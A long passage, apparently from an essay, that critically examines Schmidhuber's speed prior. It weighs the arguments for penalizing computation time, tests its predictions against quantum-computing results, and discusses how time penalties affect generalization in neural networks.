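Schmidhuber objects to the natural compromise of keeping M's approach and excluding whatever takes too long to compute, because the usual cut-offs are arbitrary. Absurdly long computations would still qualify if the only requirement were that some program can calculate how long they will take. A polynomial-time limit would admit a universe that needs n^37 steps but exclude one that needs slightly more than any polynomial. A weight that falls steadily with running time needs no cut-off.

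This is a fair complaint about cut-offs, but it counts against M only if running time matters. M would be a good prior for the programmer in the 1997 paper, who is under no time pressure. The two papers ultimately disagree about whether computation is scarce for whatever computes the world.

### Resources outside the universe

The argument assumes a Great Programmer who has limited computing power and uses it efficiently. Schmidhuber reasons that if he had large but limited computing power, he would choose the fastest way of simulating everything. Schmidhuber (2012), in *In the beginning was the code*, expects the same of any programmer "with any self-respect". The programmer need not even know that we exist. We might be a by-product of a search for the solution to some other problem, and someone searching blindly has good reason to use FAST.

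The mathematics of running all programs together holds without the programmer, and one can still suppose that the world is a computation. By 2003 Schmidhuber was relying on this supposition, which he credits to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, and said only that it seemed plausible for the generating machine to suffer from "a computational resource problem". But a machine that nobody designed has no reason to be efficient, and if nobody has to supply its resources, there is no obvious limit on how much it can compute.

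It is also unclear what the budget would consist of. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites a limit of 10^51 operations per second and kilogram for our universe, and allows that the programmer may have more. But seconds and kilograms belong to our physics, and we can't infer anything from them about a computer outside it. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't measure the outer computer's time either, since they couldn't detect a pause of a trillion steps between two moments of their lives.

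*Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) suggests that no outer computer is needed, because a computer that simulated the universe would require the universe's size and energy and so would be indistinguishable from it. Computation would then naturally be measured in physical operations. A process that takes a Turing machine an enormous number of steps might take very few physical operations, in which case the argument would give no reason to penalize it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* similarly doubts that classical Turing machines are the right standard, because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible in time and Turing machines are not.

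The scarcity premise is most believable if somebody runs our world on hardware in a world like ours, where electricity costs money and people have limited patience. Schmidhuber's 1997 paper allows for programmers inside universes that other programmers run. But then the time penalty should be only as strong as one's credence that we live in a simulation with those constraints.

### Why the weight should fall as 1/n

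Schmidhuber says that if resources are limited, a programmer is less likely to run a search the more resources it needs. This doesn't establish how quickly the likelihood falls. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he points to ordinary computers, where most data take microseconds to produce, some take seconds, a few take hours and very few take days.

He offers no counts to support the rule, which requires long computations to be very rare. A day is about 86 billion microseconds, so if the weight falls as 1/n, only one in 86 billion of the files that take at least a microsecond to compute should take a day. If it falls as 1/√n, the figure is about one in 300,000, which is at least as plausible for a personal computer. In any case, the owners of these machines want their results soon, which would itself make long computations rare.

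A better argument considers how a computation might end. If the machine has a fixed chance of failing at each step, the weight falls exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than 1/n. With a failure rate of one in a billion, the machine has a 37% chance of completing a billion steps but only about one chance in 22,000 of completing ten billion. Nobody knows the failure rate, but if every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of completing n steps is exactly 1/(n+1), which is Schmidhuber's rule.

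This is a more principled defence than the analogy with files, but it still requires an arbitrary choice, now of the prior over failure rates. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, makes the chance fall as 1/√n instead. The rule also fits oddly with a limited budget, because it makes the expected number of steps infinite, as it was for GUESS.

The 2003 version of the postulate requires only that the weight of whatever takes longer than t to compute falls *at least* as fast as 1/t. This helps with prediction because, if the true weights fall faster, S_Fast still gives every string at least a constant fraction of its true weight, and the extra loss stays small. If they fall more slowly, as 1/√t, S_Fast underrates a computation of 2^40 steps by a further 20 bits. A predictor would suffer only a modest extra loss, but the postulate would be false.

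### Why the most efficient method should be used

More than one prior fits the description "the most efficient way of computing everything", because the theorem about FAST ignores constant factors, and the prior consists largely of those factors. The simple method of sharing out steps is optimal in the same sense as FAST, but applying the 1/n rule to it would give a typical 100-bit program a weight of around 2^-(2^100), effectively zero.

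The result also depends on the computer. In December 2000, a questioner on the Everything List, an email group that discussed theories of all possible universes, proposed a computer that can duplicate itself whenever it reads a new bit of program, so that one copy continues with a 0 and the other with a 1. In phase i, it could run every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps in only 2^i units of time. Halving the weight from each phase to the next would still satisfy the postulate.

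The resulting prior is, up to a constant factor, the S_Kt that Filan and colleagues proposed sixteen years later. A program that needs t steps first succeeds in phase log t whatever its length, so its weight is about 2^-|p|/t. S_Fast counts length twice because an ordinary computer has to run programs in turn. This computer runs them in parallel, so S_Kt counts length only once. The choice between the two priors, which ranked a pair of programs in opposite orders in the previous section, therefore depends on the hardware that runs the universe.

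Schmidhuber replied that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, and that there is no evidence we need them to explain the world. But each phase stops after 2^i steps, so it makes only finitely many copies. A better reply would be that the copies also use resources, which must be counted. This is reasonable, but it requires a view about whether time or hardware is scarcer outside the universe.

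Wei Dai (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, argued that each new bit of information should reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2, not 4. If a world's laws leave n events to chance, the events can turn out in 2^n ways, and if each outcome has a weight of 2^-n, the weights add up to 1. S_Fast roughly squares each weight, so they add up to only 2^-n, and forty chance events reduce the weight of the whole group by a factor of about a trillion. S_Fast therefore implies that apparent randomness has a hidden pattern. This implication comes from penalizing length twice, and someone could accept that computation is scarce without accepting the implication.

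### Counting observers

Schmidhuber also argues for a preference for fast programs by counting observers. At any given time, he says, most of the universes computed so far that contain you will have been produced by one of the shortest and fastest programs that compute you.

In a long run of FAST, a program's speed has little effect on how many copies of you it produces. If two 100-bit programs both compute you, one in 2^10 steps and the other in 2^20, the faster one first succeeds in phase 110 and the slower one in phase 120. Each repeats its work in every later phase, so by the end of phase 200 the faster program has produced you 91 times and the slower one 81 times, and the ratio keeps approaching 1. S_Fast still gives the faster program about a thousand times the weight. That factor comes from the assumption that the run probably stops early, so counting copies doesn't independently support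 it.

*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* assigns weight directly to each step of the computation. Suppose you live in a simulation and instruct the computer to run it a trillion times slower from now on if the billionth digit of π is odd. If later steps count for less, finding that you still exist is evidence that the digit is even. The post favors a weight of 1/n² for the nth step. This is Schmidhuber's rule in another form, since the weights of all the steps after the nth add up to about 1/n.

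The 1/n² weights are meant to solve a real problem. An endlessly growing universe may contain infinitely many copies of you, and weighting whole programs does not determine how to divide a program's weight among them. But even someone who accepts the 1/n² weights must decide what they apply to. If each moment of your life counts once, when the computer finishes it, slowing the simulation reduces your total weight. If every step spent on you counts, each moment takes more steps in the slower simulation, and your total weight stays about the same.

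A commenter suggests applying Solomonoff's prior a second time, to places in a computation, so that places with shorter descriptions get more weight. Step 2^1000 has a weight of 2^-2000 under the inverse-square rule, but it would have a far larger weight under the commenter's rule because its number is easy to describe. Late moments would then be improbable only to the extent that they are hard to describe.

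Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, develops an approach of this kind. A complete theory consists of a program that generates the universe and another that locates an observer in it and extracts what the observer sees. Hutter says we should choose the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce all the observations so far, regardless of running time. He describes quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, as "computationally a nightmare" but says this does not affect its status as a theory of electrical, magnetic and chemical processes.

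Hutter estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps only a tenth of that. Picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. Locating one person in the universe that modern cosmology describes therefore adds only about 111 bits.

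By contrast, a tiny program can generate a "universe" that consists of the whole numbers written one after another in binary. This universe contains every possible history somewhere, but specifying where ours begins takes about as many bits as writing it out. A program that runs all computable universes has a milder version of this problem, because we must specify which program is ours to find ourselves in its output. The total description is slightly longer than that of the single-universe theory. The saving that Schmidhuber found in running all the universes therefore disappears once the observer's location is included, and the ensemble needs some other justification.

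A penalty for the bits needed to locate an observer can resemble a time penalty. If a universe contains twice as many places where an observer might be, specifying ours takes about one more bit, and the speed prior also adds one bit when the number of steps doubles. The two penalties differ when extra computation adds no places. If a universe performs a trillion hidden steps before each visible event, locating an observer in it is no harder, so Hutter would add no penalty for those steps, while the speed prior would add about 40 bits.

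### A claim about where the data come from

Unlike the tractability argument, Schmidhuber's argument bases the time penalty on a factual claim about the source of the data. If the claim is true, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power should assign lower probability to worlds that take longer to compute. Otherwise, even a reasoner with little computing power needs another reason to do so.

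One observable consequence of the claim is that large quantum computers will not work well. Dai gave an example in which an encryption key is worth $4 million to you, and you can crack it with a $2 million quantum computer or a $3 million classical one. Someone who believes in Solomonoff's prior buys the quantum computer, while someone who believes in the speed prior pays the extra million for the classical one. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: my current position*, responded by asking whether the choice between the two priors was therefore an empirical question, which one could investigate by building a small quantum computer. Dai offered another reading, on which universes that take a long time to compute exist too, and adopting the speed prior means not caring much about them. On that reading, the speed prior isn't a factual claim, so no experiment could refute it.

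Even on the factual reading, someone who adopts the speed prior outright may be unable to test it. If the prior gives almost no weight to worlds with working quantum computers, a person who sees a quantum computer work should conclude that they are hallucinating. To test the prior fairly, they need some credence in the alternative, that nothing limits the computation and M is the right prior.

But that credence largely removes the penalty. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Schmidhuber's argument and gives the remaining 10% to M. Their prior is then a mixture in which every program keeps at least a tenth of the weight M gives it, however long it runs, so the penalty can never exceed a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. The speed prior penalizes a trillion steps by 40 bits. Keeping a penalty that large would require being sure of the argument to within about one part in a trillion. Nobody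 can be that sure when so much is unsettled about what the resources are and how fast the weight should fall.

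## The evidence from physics

If worlds that take very long to compute are improbable, ours should show signs of being quick to compute. In 2000, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derived two such signs from S_Fast: a short, fast program produces whatever looks random in nature, and the universe will probably not get many times older than it is now. The paper doesn't list the failure of quantum computers among its predictions, and it mentions quantum computation only to say that it is compatible with a universe run by a program. By 2003 Schmidhuber had added the prediction that "Large scale quantum computation will not work well", because it would need exponentially growing resources in interfering parallel universes.

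### Patterns behind random events

A free neutron decays after about fifteen minutes on average, and quantum theory gives only the probability that it will decay at any moment. Schmidhuber expects a pseudorandom generator inside the universe's program to fix the exact time. The same generator would fix the results of quantum measurements, so a simple rule would connect the decays of neutrons that are far apart. He adds that the rule can't be too obvious, since a world with an obvious pattern might be too simple for observers to evolve.

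This prediction comes from counting program length twice (see the previous section), so evidence that decays are truly random would count against S_Fast but not S_Kt.

Forecasting decay times better than quantum theory allows would confirm the prediction, but nobody has done so yet. It is less clear what would refute it, and Schmidhuber concedes that no fixed period of failed searching would. In 2000 he suggested that there was no evidence because nobody had looked for it systematically, and in 2003 he suggested that few people had looked.

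Ordinary statistical tests can't settle the question. They check, for instance, whether each three-digit sequence turns up about once in a thousand places. Devices that turn quantum measurements into random digits can pass such tests, but the digits of π pass them too, as Schmidhuber points out in the Serious Science lecture.

A more thorough test would look for the generator itself. Phase i of FAST takes i × 2^i steps, so a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second could finish phase 60 in just over a minute and phase 78 in about nine months, but phase 90 would take around 3,500 years. A search through phase 78 that found nothing would rule out every generator whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most 78 bits, but it would not rule out a generator with a 128-bit seed.

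Even this assumes that the recorded data are complete and in the right order. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that the pattern in 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 is easy to see, but much harder to see if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 remain. A laboratory records a tiny fraction of the universe's decays, and nobody knows the order in which a generator would have processed them. So a failed search would be weak evidence against S_Fast, which gives the simplest generators the most weight.

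Schmidhuber also predicts that algorithms relying on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well. This prediction is no easier to test, because if the hidden pseudorandom generator is good enough, such algorithms will work just as they would with real randomness.

### Why Bell tests leave room for a generator

The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that a large class of hidden causes can't explain the predictions of quantum theory. His theorem concerns pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. One version of the theorem uses a game for two distant laboratories. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit of its own. They win if their answers differ when both receive a 1 and agree in the other three cases.

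If each answer depends only on the local instruction and on whatever the particles carried from their common source, the laboratories win at most 75% of the time. Quantum theory allows about 85%. Since 2015, physicists have run tests of this kind with the laboratories too far apart for light to carry a message between them before both had answered, and the results still exceed the 75% limit.

Schmidhuber is right that Bell's result is no evidence against a deterministic universe. A program that computes both laboratories can read both instructions before it produces either answer. It can take the next pseudorandom digit as the first answer and then choose the second so that the pair wins 85% of the time. The answers in each laboratory are still an even mix of 0s and 1s, whatever happens in the other. This takes only a few steps per pair, so a speed prior hardly penalizes it. The program is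 nonlocal, meaning that an answer can depend on a distant instruction, so Bell's theorem doesn't exclude it. The program also computes the experimenters' choices, so it could instead correlate those choices with the particles in advance.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* suggests a neater version of the idea, in which simple processors, each interacting with only a few neighbours, might compute the universe. This assumes that the pseudorandom part needs no more long-distance communication than the known laws do. Bell tests indicate that it does need more, unless there is a hidden correlation between the experimenters' choices and the particles.

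Discovering a nonlocal generator could also make it possible to send messages faster than light, which relativity gives strong reason to think impossible. Anyone in the second laboratory who could calculate the generator's digits in advance could sometimes tell from their own result which instruction the first laboratory had received. Schmidhuber allows that the program may somehow prevent its own discovery. That would preserve the ban on such messages, but the search he recommends would then have to fail.

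### How long the universe will last

The prediction about the universe's age follows from the 1/t rule. If every moment takes about the same number of steps to compute, a universe that lasts 2^n times as long needs 2^n times as many steps, so the chance that ours will reach 2^n times its present age is at most 2^-n. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 28 billion years is at most about a half, and its chance of reaching 10 trillion years, when the smallest stars should still be shining, is at most about one in 700.

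The bound depends on how the amount of computation needed for each moment changes over time. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* makes an exception for a universe whose early states are much harder to compute than its later ones. Later moments may also need more computation than earlier ones. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the number of operations the universe can have performed grows with the square of its age, because light has longer to travel and so more matter comes within range. If the simulation's steps grow in the same way, the chance falls to a half at 19.5 billion years.

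Schmidhuber's prediction would be strongly undermined only if the universe survived for many times its present age. Since he published it, the universe has aged by about two parts in a billion, too little to test it. Standard cosmology expects the expansion to continue far beyond the predicted limits, but this expectation extrapolates from the laws observed so far, and the speed prior gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation.

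The same formula follows from an argument that doesn't involve computation time. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, whom *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites, assumed that we live at a random moment in the universe's lifetime. The chance that this moment falls within the first 1/k of that lifetime is 1/k, so the chance that the universe lasts at least k times its present age is also 1/k. If the universe did end early, Gott's argument would explain it as well as a penalty on computation time would.

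### The cost of a long history in bits

Laboratories can test the prediction about quantum computers much sooner. The implications of a success depend on how heavily a speed prior penalizes the computation.

Lloyd starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that the maximum number of elementary operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Dividing the energy among many parts that work in parallel leaves the total rate unchanged. He multiplies the limit for the matter within the visible universe by the universe's age and gets about 10^120 operations. The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is 398.6, so a history of that many steps incurs a penalty of about 399 bits.

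*The Observer World* (2026) puts the total at 10^121 operations, which gives a penalty of 402 bits. Errors in this estimate hardly matter, since a factor of ten changes the penalty by only 3.3 bits. The paper also calculates that 203 bits are enough to number every moment since the Big Bang, if each lasts one Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. The penalty would be roughly that size if a computer updated the whole universe at once and only elapsed time counted. Even 402 bits is only about 0.25% of the 160,000 bits that Hutter allows for the laws of physics.

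But Lloyd's figure is a lower bound on the work needed to simulate the universe on a *quantum* computer. The basic unit of such a computer is the qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states. A full description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, and the obvious classical simulation updates all of them at every stage. That simulation therefore takes at least 2^n steps, so its penalty is at least n bits.

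This penalty is modest for one experiment but enormous for the universe, because Lloyd estimates that matter can hold about 10^90 bits of information. Tracking the amplitudes of 10^90 qubits would incur a penalty of about 10^90 bits, compared with 399 bits for the same history on an ideal quantum computer. If a speed prior measures time on a classical machine, it must therefore favour worlds in which ordinary matter is computed approximately and most of the amplitudes are never worked out.

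In such a world, a quantum computer might fail because the shortcuts would break down, but a small one need not. The prior penalizes the program's total running time, and an experiment adds little to an already huge total. Simulating 300 qubits in full takes about 2 × 10^90 steps, which lengthens a history of 10^120 steps by two parts in 10^30 and leaves its penalty at 399 bits. A world that takes shortcuts elsewhere but simulates every 300-qubit computer faithfully is therefore penalized hardly more than one in which those computers fail.

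The penalty becomes noticeable only at about 400 qubits. From there it rises by one bit per qubit, so a 1,000-qubit computation with no faster classical method would add about 600 bits. The threshold would be lower if the rest of history took fewer steps. A program that computed only what people observe might need 10^50 steps, which would put the threshold at 166 qubits, but it would also need extra instructions about what to leave out. Schmidhuber is right that the resources grow exponentially, but this implies failure only for quantum computers above the threshold.

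### What quantum computers have done so far

Quantum computers are approaching sizes at which this matters. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. In September 2026, Starr reported that an IBM quantum computer had completed in 19 seconds a computation that might take a supercomputer a century (*IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*). The Russian newspaper Российская газета describes a Chinese machine that took 25 microseconds to complete a task that would take the El Capitan supercomputer 10^42 years (*Квантовый компьютер за 25 микросекунд решил задачу*, 2026).

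We can convert these times into bits using El Capitan's speed of 10^18 operations per second. The table assumes the same speed for the supercomputer in the IBM comparison.

| Computation | Steps | Cost of the time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's 19-second run, done classically | 3 × 10^27 | 91 bits |
| The Chinese machine's task, done classically | 3 × 10^67 | 224 bits |
| The universe's history, counted in Lloyd's quantum operations | 10^120 | 399 bits |
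| 1,000 qubits, tracking every amplitude | 10^301 | 1,000 bits |

The penalties for these experiments are all below 399 bits, and the classical simulation times probably overstate them. A real supercomputer has room for the amplitudes of only about 50 qubits, so to simulate more it has to use slower methods that save memory. The reference machine has unlimited memory, so it could track all of Willow's amplitudes through a few thousand operations in about 2^117 steps, which is a penalty of 117 bits.

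It is also uncertain whether the quantum computers did what their builders believe. Starr (2026) explains in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that checking a quantum computer's answer can require a prohibitively long classical calculation. A world that took computational shortcuts could return plausible noise without anyone noticing.

In *Researchers achieve quantum advantage*, Davison (2026) reports that IBM and the University of Chicago ran computations that year beyond the leading classical simulation methods and provided grounds to trust the results. According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, the team used "doped Clifford" circuits. Clifford circuits consist of operations that a classical computer can simulate quickly, and doping adds some that it can't. The team combined these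 circuits with codes that certify the computation. The company Algorithmiq likewise validated the process of computation instead of comparing the answer with a classical one. Such checks make it harder to dismiss the results as noise, although a public tracker still compares claims of quantum advantage with the best classical methods.

Suppose that shortcuts must break down somewhere between 0 and 399 bits of classical cost, and that every breaking point is equally likely. They would then have about a 44% chance of surviving a 224-bit experiment. A theory without shortcuts predicts success with near certainty, so a successful experiment favours it by a factor of a little over two. These odds are only illustrative, but they suggest that the existing machines provide weak evidence against a time penalty.

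A more ambitious goal is to break widely used forms of encryption with Shor's algorithm, which would factor very large numbers quickly on a large enough quantum computer. This requires fault tolerance, meaning that the machine corrects its errors faster than they build up. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson has described a fault-tolerant run of the algorithm that factors 15 into 3 × 5 as only a few steps beyond what several groups have demonstrated.

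In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber limits his prediction to such machines. He says that quantum computers that simulate other quantum systems may work nicely, as may adiabatic ones, which reach an answer by changing a physical system slowly. This compromise works only if these machines remain specialized, because a machine that can simulate any quantum system can simulate a code-breaking quantum computer, and a fully general adiabatic machine can run the same algorithms with only a polynomial slowdown.

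Factoring isn't the best test, because classical computers can factor a number without simulating Shor's algorithm. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit encryption key is about 2^112 steps, far below the 399-bit threshold. A classical world could produce the right factors in that many steps, although its program would have to be longer to detect that somebody was trying to factor a number. A better test would be a computation that hundreds or thousands of reliable qubits can perform, that people can check, and for which nobody knows a classical method faster than simulating the qubits.

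### Laws that are short but slow

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that evidence from physics favours penalizing hypotheses for their length rather than their computation time. The equation that summarizes the standard model of particle physics fits on a single page, yet quantum systems are hard to simulate. Physicists know many approximations that give almost the same results much faster, but there is no sign that the universe follows any of them.

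M predicts that the exact laws hold everywhere, while a speed prior on a classical machine predicts that they fail wherever an exact calculation would take too much computation. Under M, a shortcut makes a hypothesis less probable, because the program needs extra instructions to describe the approximation and specify when to apply it. Under the speed prior, adding even a very long list of such instructions makes the hypothesis more probable if it avoids a penalty of 10^90 bits.

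Much of the evidence for quantum theory doesn't distinguish between these predictions. Some of the theory's most precise confirmations concern one or a few particles, which a classical computer can simulate well. Ordinary matter contains vast numbers of particles, but approximations often predict its visible behaviour accurately, so a world computed with them might look the same to us. Large entangled systems under precise control provide a better test because known approximations fail there. Hubinger's argument therefore gets stronger as quantum computers grow.

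His argument is strongest as a point about how physicists discovered these laws. They looked for compact equations and accepted quantum mechanics even though it is hard to calculate with. If they had insisted on laws that a classical computer can simulate quickly, they would have rejected the most accurate theory they have. Someone could still say that the world's program only approximates the compact equations, but so far no one has detected a discrepancy.

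### Measuring time on a quantum computer

A defender of speed priors can reply that the penalty of 10^90 bits comes from choosing the wrong reference machine. If the reference machine is a quantum computer, a program can follow the laws of physics directly. Lloyd's figure is a lower bound, but if an actual simulation came close to it, the penalty for the universe's whole history would be about 400 bits. A speed prior and M would then treat quantum mechanics almost alike, and working quantum computers would not count against either.

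The reply is effective, but accepting it means giving up much of what Schmidhuber wanted, including his prediction about quantum computers. His argument for a hidden generator is also lost, because a quantum computer naturally outputs a probability for each result. The prior would then have to weight programs that assign probabilities to the data, as Solomonoff's theory allows, instead of programs that print the data.

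It is unclear why anyone would choose a quantum machine before seeing the evidence for quantum mechanics. The choice hardly affects M, but under a speed prior it can change a program's penalty by one bit for every qubit. Someone who adopts the quantum machine because physics turned out to be quantum has used the data to choose the prior. If physicists later discovered processes that even quantum computers could not simulate quickly, the same reasoning would justify changing the machine again, and the penalty could never count against the physics we find.

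A defender of the speed prior can avoid this by dividing credence between machines in advance, which limits the extra penalty just as some credence in M did. With a weight of 1% on the quantum machine, the limit is 6.7 bits. The dispute about quantum computers then almost disappears, because a penalty of about 400 bits is small compared with the length of the laws. But the defender can then no longer claim that the speed prior makes bold predictions about quantum computing.

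### Whether a fast classical simulation exists

The defender could instead keep the classical machine and question whether quantum mechanics is slow to simulate. The usual simulation method takes exponential time, but a faster one might exist. If an n-qubit computation needed only n^10 classical steps, the penalty for 1,000 qubits would be about 100 bits instead of 1,000, and a speed prior would give no reason to expect a quantum computer to fail.

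P is the class of decision problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, and BQP is the class that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most experts believe that BQP is larger, but Aaronson (2026) makes clear in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this was still unproved in November 2026.

That post concerns a result about where a large quantum advantage can't occur. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string by making T queries to it, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the string's digits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence proved with a Claude model, implies that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, some digit has a substantial influence on it. A classical algorithm can look up that digit, simplify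 the polynomial and repeat. For most strings, it finds the quantum algorithm's likely answer after a number of queries polynomial in T.

This removes one class of conceivable exponential speed-ups, but not the ones that matter most here. Aaronson stresses that it doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which exploits a highly regular structure, or the simulation of physics and chemistry. It also concerns only the number of queries, and the classical algorithm may need many steps to decide which digit to look up.

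Other proofs in the same month came closer to showing that some calculations are inherently slow. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that calculating the permanent, a certain sum over the entries of a square table of numbers, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. In quantum optics, the permanent gives the amplitudes for identical photons passing through a network of mirrors. But simulating such an experiment only requires producing results with roughly the right frequencies, which may be easier than calculating permanents exactly, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast simulation.

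By 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated the problem as unsolved. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether quantum computers are hard to simulate, since BQP could equal P even if P ≠ NP.

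The failure to find a fast method is some evidence that none exists, but new algorithms can overturn such expectations. Cryptographers had been adopting encryption based on certain structured lattice problems because they thought quantum computers could not solve them efficiently. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI at Anthropic has found a quantum algorithm for these problems whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, although it is impractical at realistic sizes. Rumours of a fast classical factoring method also circulated that month, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of one. If one exists, Shor's algorithm could work in a world that a classical computer could compute efficiently.

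This uncertainty limits how much evidence any quantum computer could provide. Suppose a believer in the speed prior gives a 1% chance to the existence of a fast classical simulation. A successful computation on 1,000 qubits would then have a probability of at least about 1%, because the computer would work if the simulation exists. M predicts success with near certainty, so the result would favour M by a factor of about 100, rather than the 2^600 implied by the raw penalty. The believer would also have to become almost certain that a fast simulation exists. A later proof that none exists would restore the full penalty.

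### Things that had to be fast

Hubinger proposes a more limited role for the speed prior. Fundamental physics seems to favour short descriptions, but many things in the world came about under pressure to save time and energy. Brains, for example, have a great deal of memory but slow neurons, so long chains of calculation take them a long time. Since fast computation tends to use less energy, a speed prior may be a good guide to whatever evolution or engineering has made efficient.

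It is plausible to penalize a hypothesis for its running time when physics limits how many steps the process it describes could have taken. Suppose two programs have predicted a chess player's moves equally well so far. One examines a trillion positions in sequence before each move, and the other compares the board with a few thousand remembered patterns. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so a person with a minute to think can't be carrying out the first program. A penalty of one bit per doubling of running time would be too lenient here, because beyond a certain number of steps it is practically impossible for the player to be running the program.

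The reason for this penalty, however, is that we know neurons are slow. The penalty applies to the calculation inside the player's head, but a physical simulation of that head could still take an astronomical number of steps. A reasoner who started with M could learn from experience that brains are slow and then expect the same of the next brain. The success of fast models of people would therefore support a time penalty for models of people, but not for laws of physics.

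## What happens when learners are charged for computation

Engineers can also test a computation penalty by training a machine learning system with one and measuring how well it predicts. Some neural networks process an input repeatedly and learn when to stop. To keep them from taking as many steps as they can, designers add what *PAR* (2026) calls a ponder penalty, which grows with the number of steps. In *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, Bricman (2022) treats this as a practical version of a speed prior and thinks it must reduce accuracy somewhat, since a network could always use more time to refine its guess.

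### Lookup tables and unrolled loops

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger describes a more serious danger, which is that a time penalty can favour programs that work on the training examples and fail on everything else. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores the answer to every question seen so far. It may be quick to consult, but it has no answer to a new question. A milder case is an unrolled loop. An ordinary loop repeats an instruction as often as necessary, whereas an unrolled loop contains a fixed number of copies of the instruction, say ten. This saves the time of checking when to stop, but the program fails on inputs that need more than ten repetitions.

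Hubinger's example is a box of bouncing spheres. In the training data, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A short program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbouring pairs. The faster program predicts well until the spheres mix, then misses collisions between spheres that started far apart.

Suppose there are 1,000 spheres with ten neighbours each. The short program checks 499,500 pairs at every moment, and the fast one checks 5,000. S_Kt adds one bit of penalty per doubling of running time, so being 100 times as fast reduces the penalty by only 6.6 bits. Almost any instruction about which pairs to skip would add more than that to the program's length. But if every check adds one bit, the fast program avoids nearly 500,000 bits of penalty at every moment, enough to outweigh a very long list of neighbours. Hubinger's warning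 therefore applies mainly to strong penalties, such as a fixed number of bits per step, and much less to the logarithmic penalty that Filan and colleagues studied.

Even a strong penalty on computation time can still lead to a correct program. For example, a program can divide the box into cells, track which cell each sphere is in, and compare only spheres in the same or adjoining cells. This program is fast and still works after the spheres mix, although its instructions are longer. Hubinger also grants that even a speed-weighted learner would learn the general rule from more varied training data in which distant spheres meet.

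Neural networks fail in similar ways. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can't take more sequential steps on a longer problem. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers on tasks such as reporting whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The best networks got more than 99% right on sequences like those in training, but did worse on longer sequences and on those with unusual numbers of 1s. They probably added up all the 1s at once and then had to know whether the total was odd, which they had learned only for common totals. Networks that went through the sequence one digit at a time made no errors.

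In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared a network that repeats one layer with a network of separate layers. Five characters hold balls of different colours, and the network must identify who holds which after a series of swaps. The looped network applied its layer once per swap, while the other had seven layers, which took about as much computation on the training examples. Both learned to handle 2 to 10 swaps perfectly. On 11 to 19 swaps, the looped network got all five balls right 90.6% of the time and the seven-layer network 28.1%. On 40 to 80 swaps, both almost always failed. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) traces such failures in looped networks to small errors that build up because the repeated step does little to correct them.

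These results support the claim that reusing an instruction generalizes better than copying it. They are only indirect evidence about time penalties, since nobody penalized the networks for computation time. The loop's advantage was also fragile, as its score on 11 to 19 swaps fell to 0.3% when Jung and colleagues described each swap in several symbols instead of one and labelled every symbol's position.

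### Size, depth and machine steps

Whether a lookup table counts as fast depends on the measure of speed. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, which corresponds to the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which corresponds to the time needed if the gates work in parallel. S_Fast and S_Kt count machine steps, which can be measured as an average or a maximum over inputs.

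The table compares three circuits that determine whether 1,024 digits contain an odd number of 1s, using gates with two inputs each.

| Method | Size | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the digits one after another | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on | 1,023 | 10 |
| Look up the whole sequence in a table | more than 2^1,000 | more than 1,000 |

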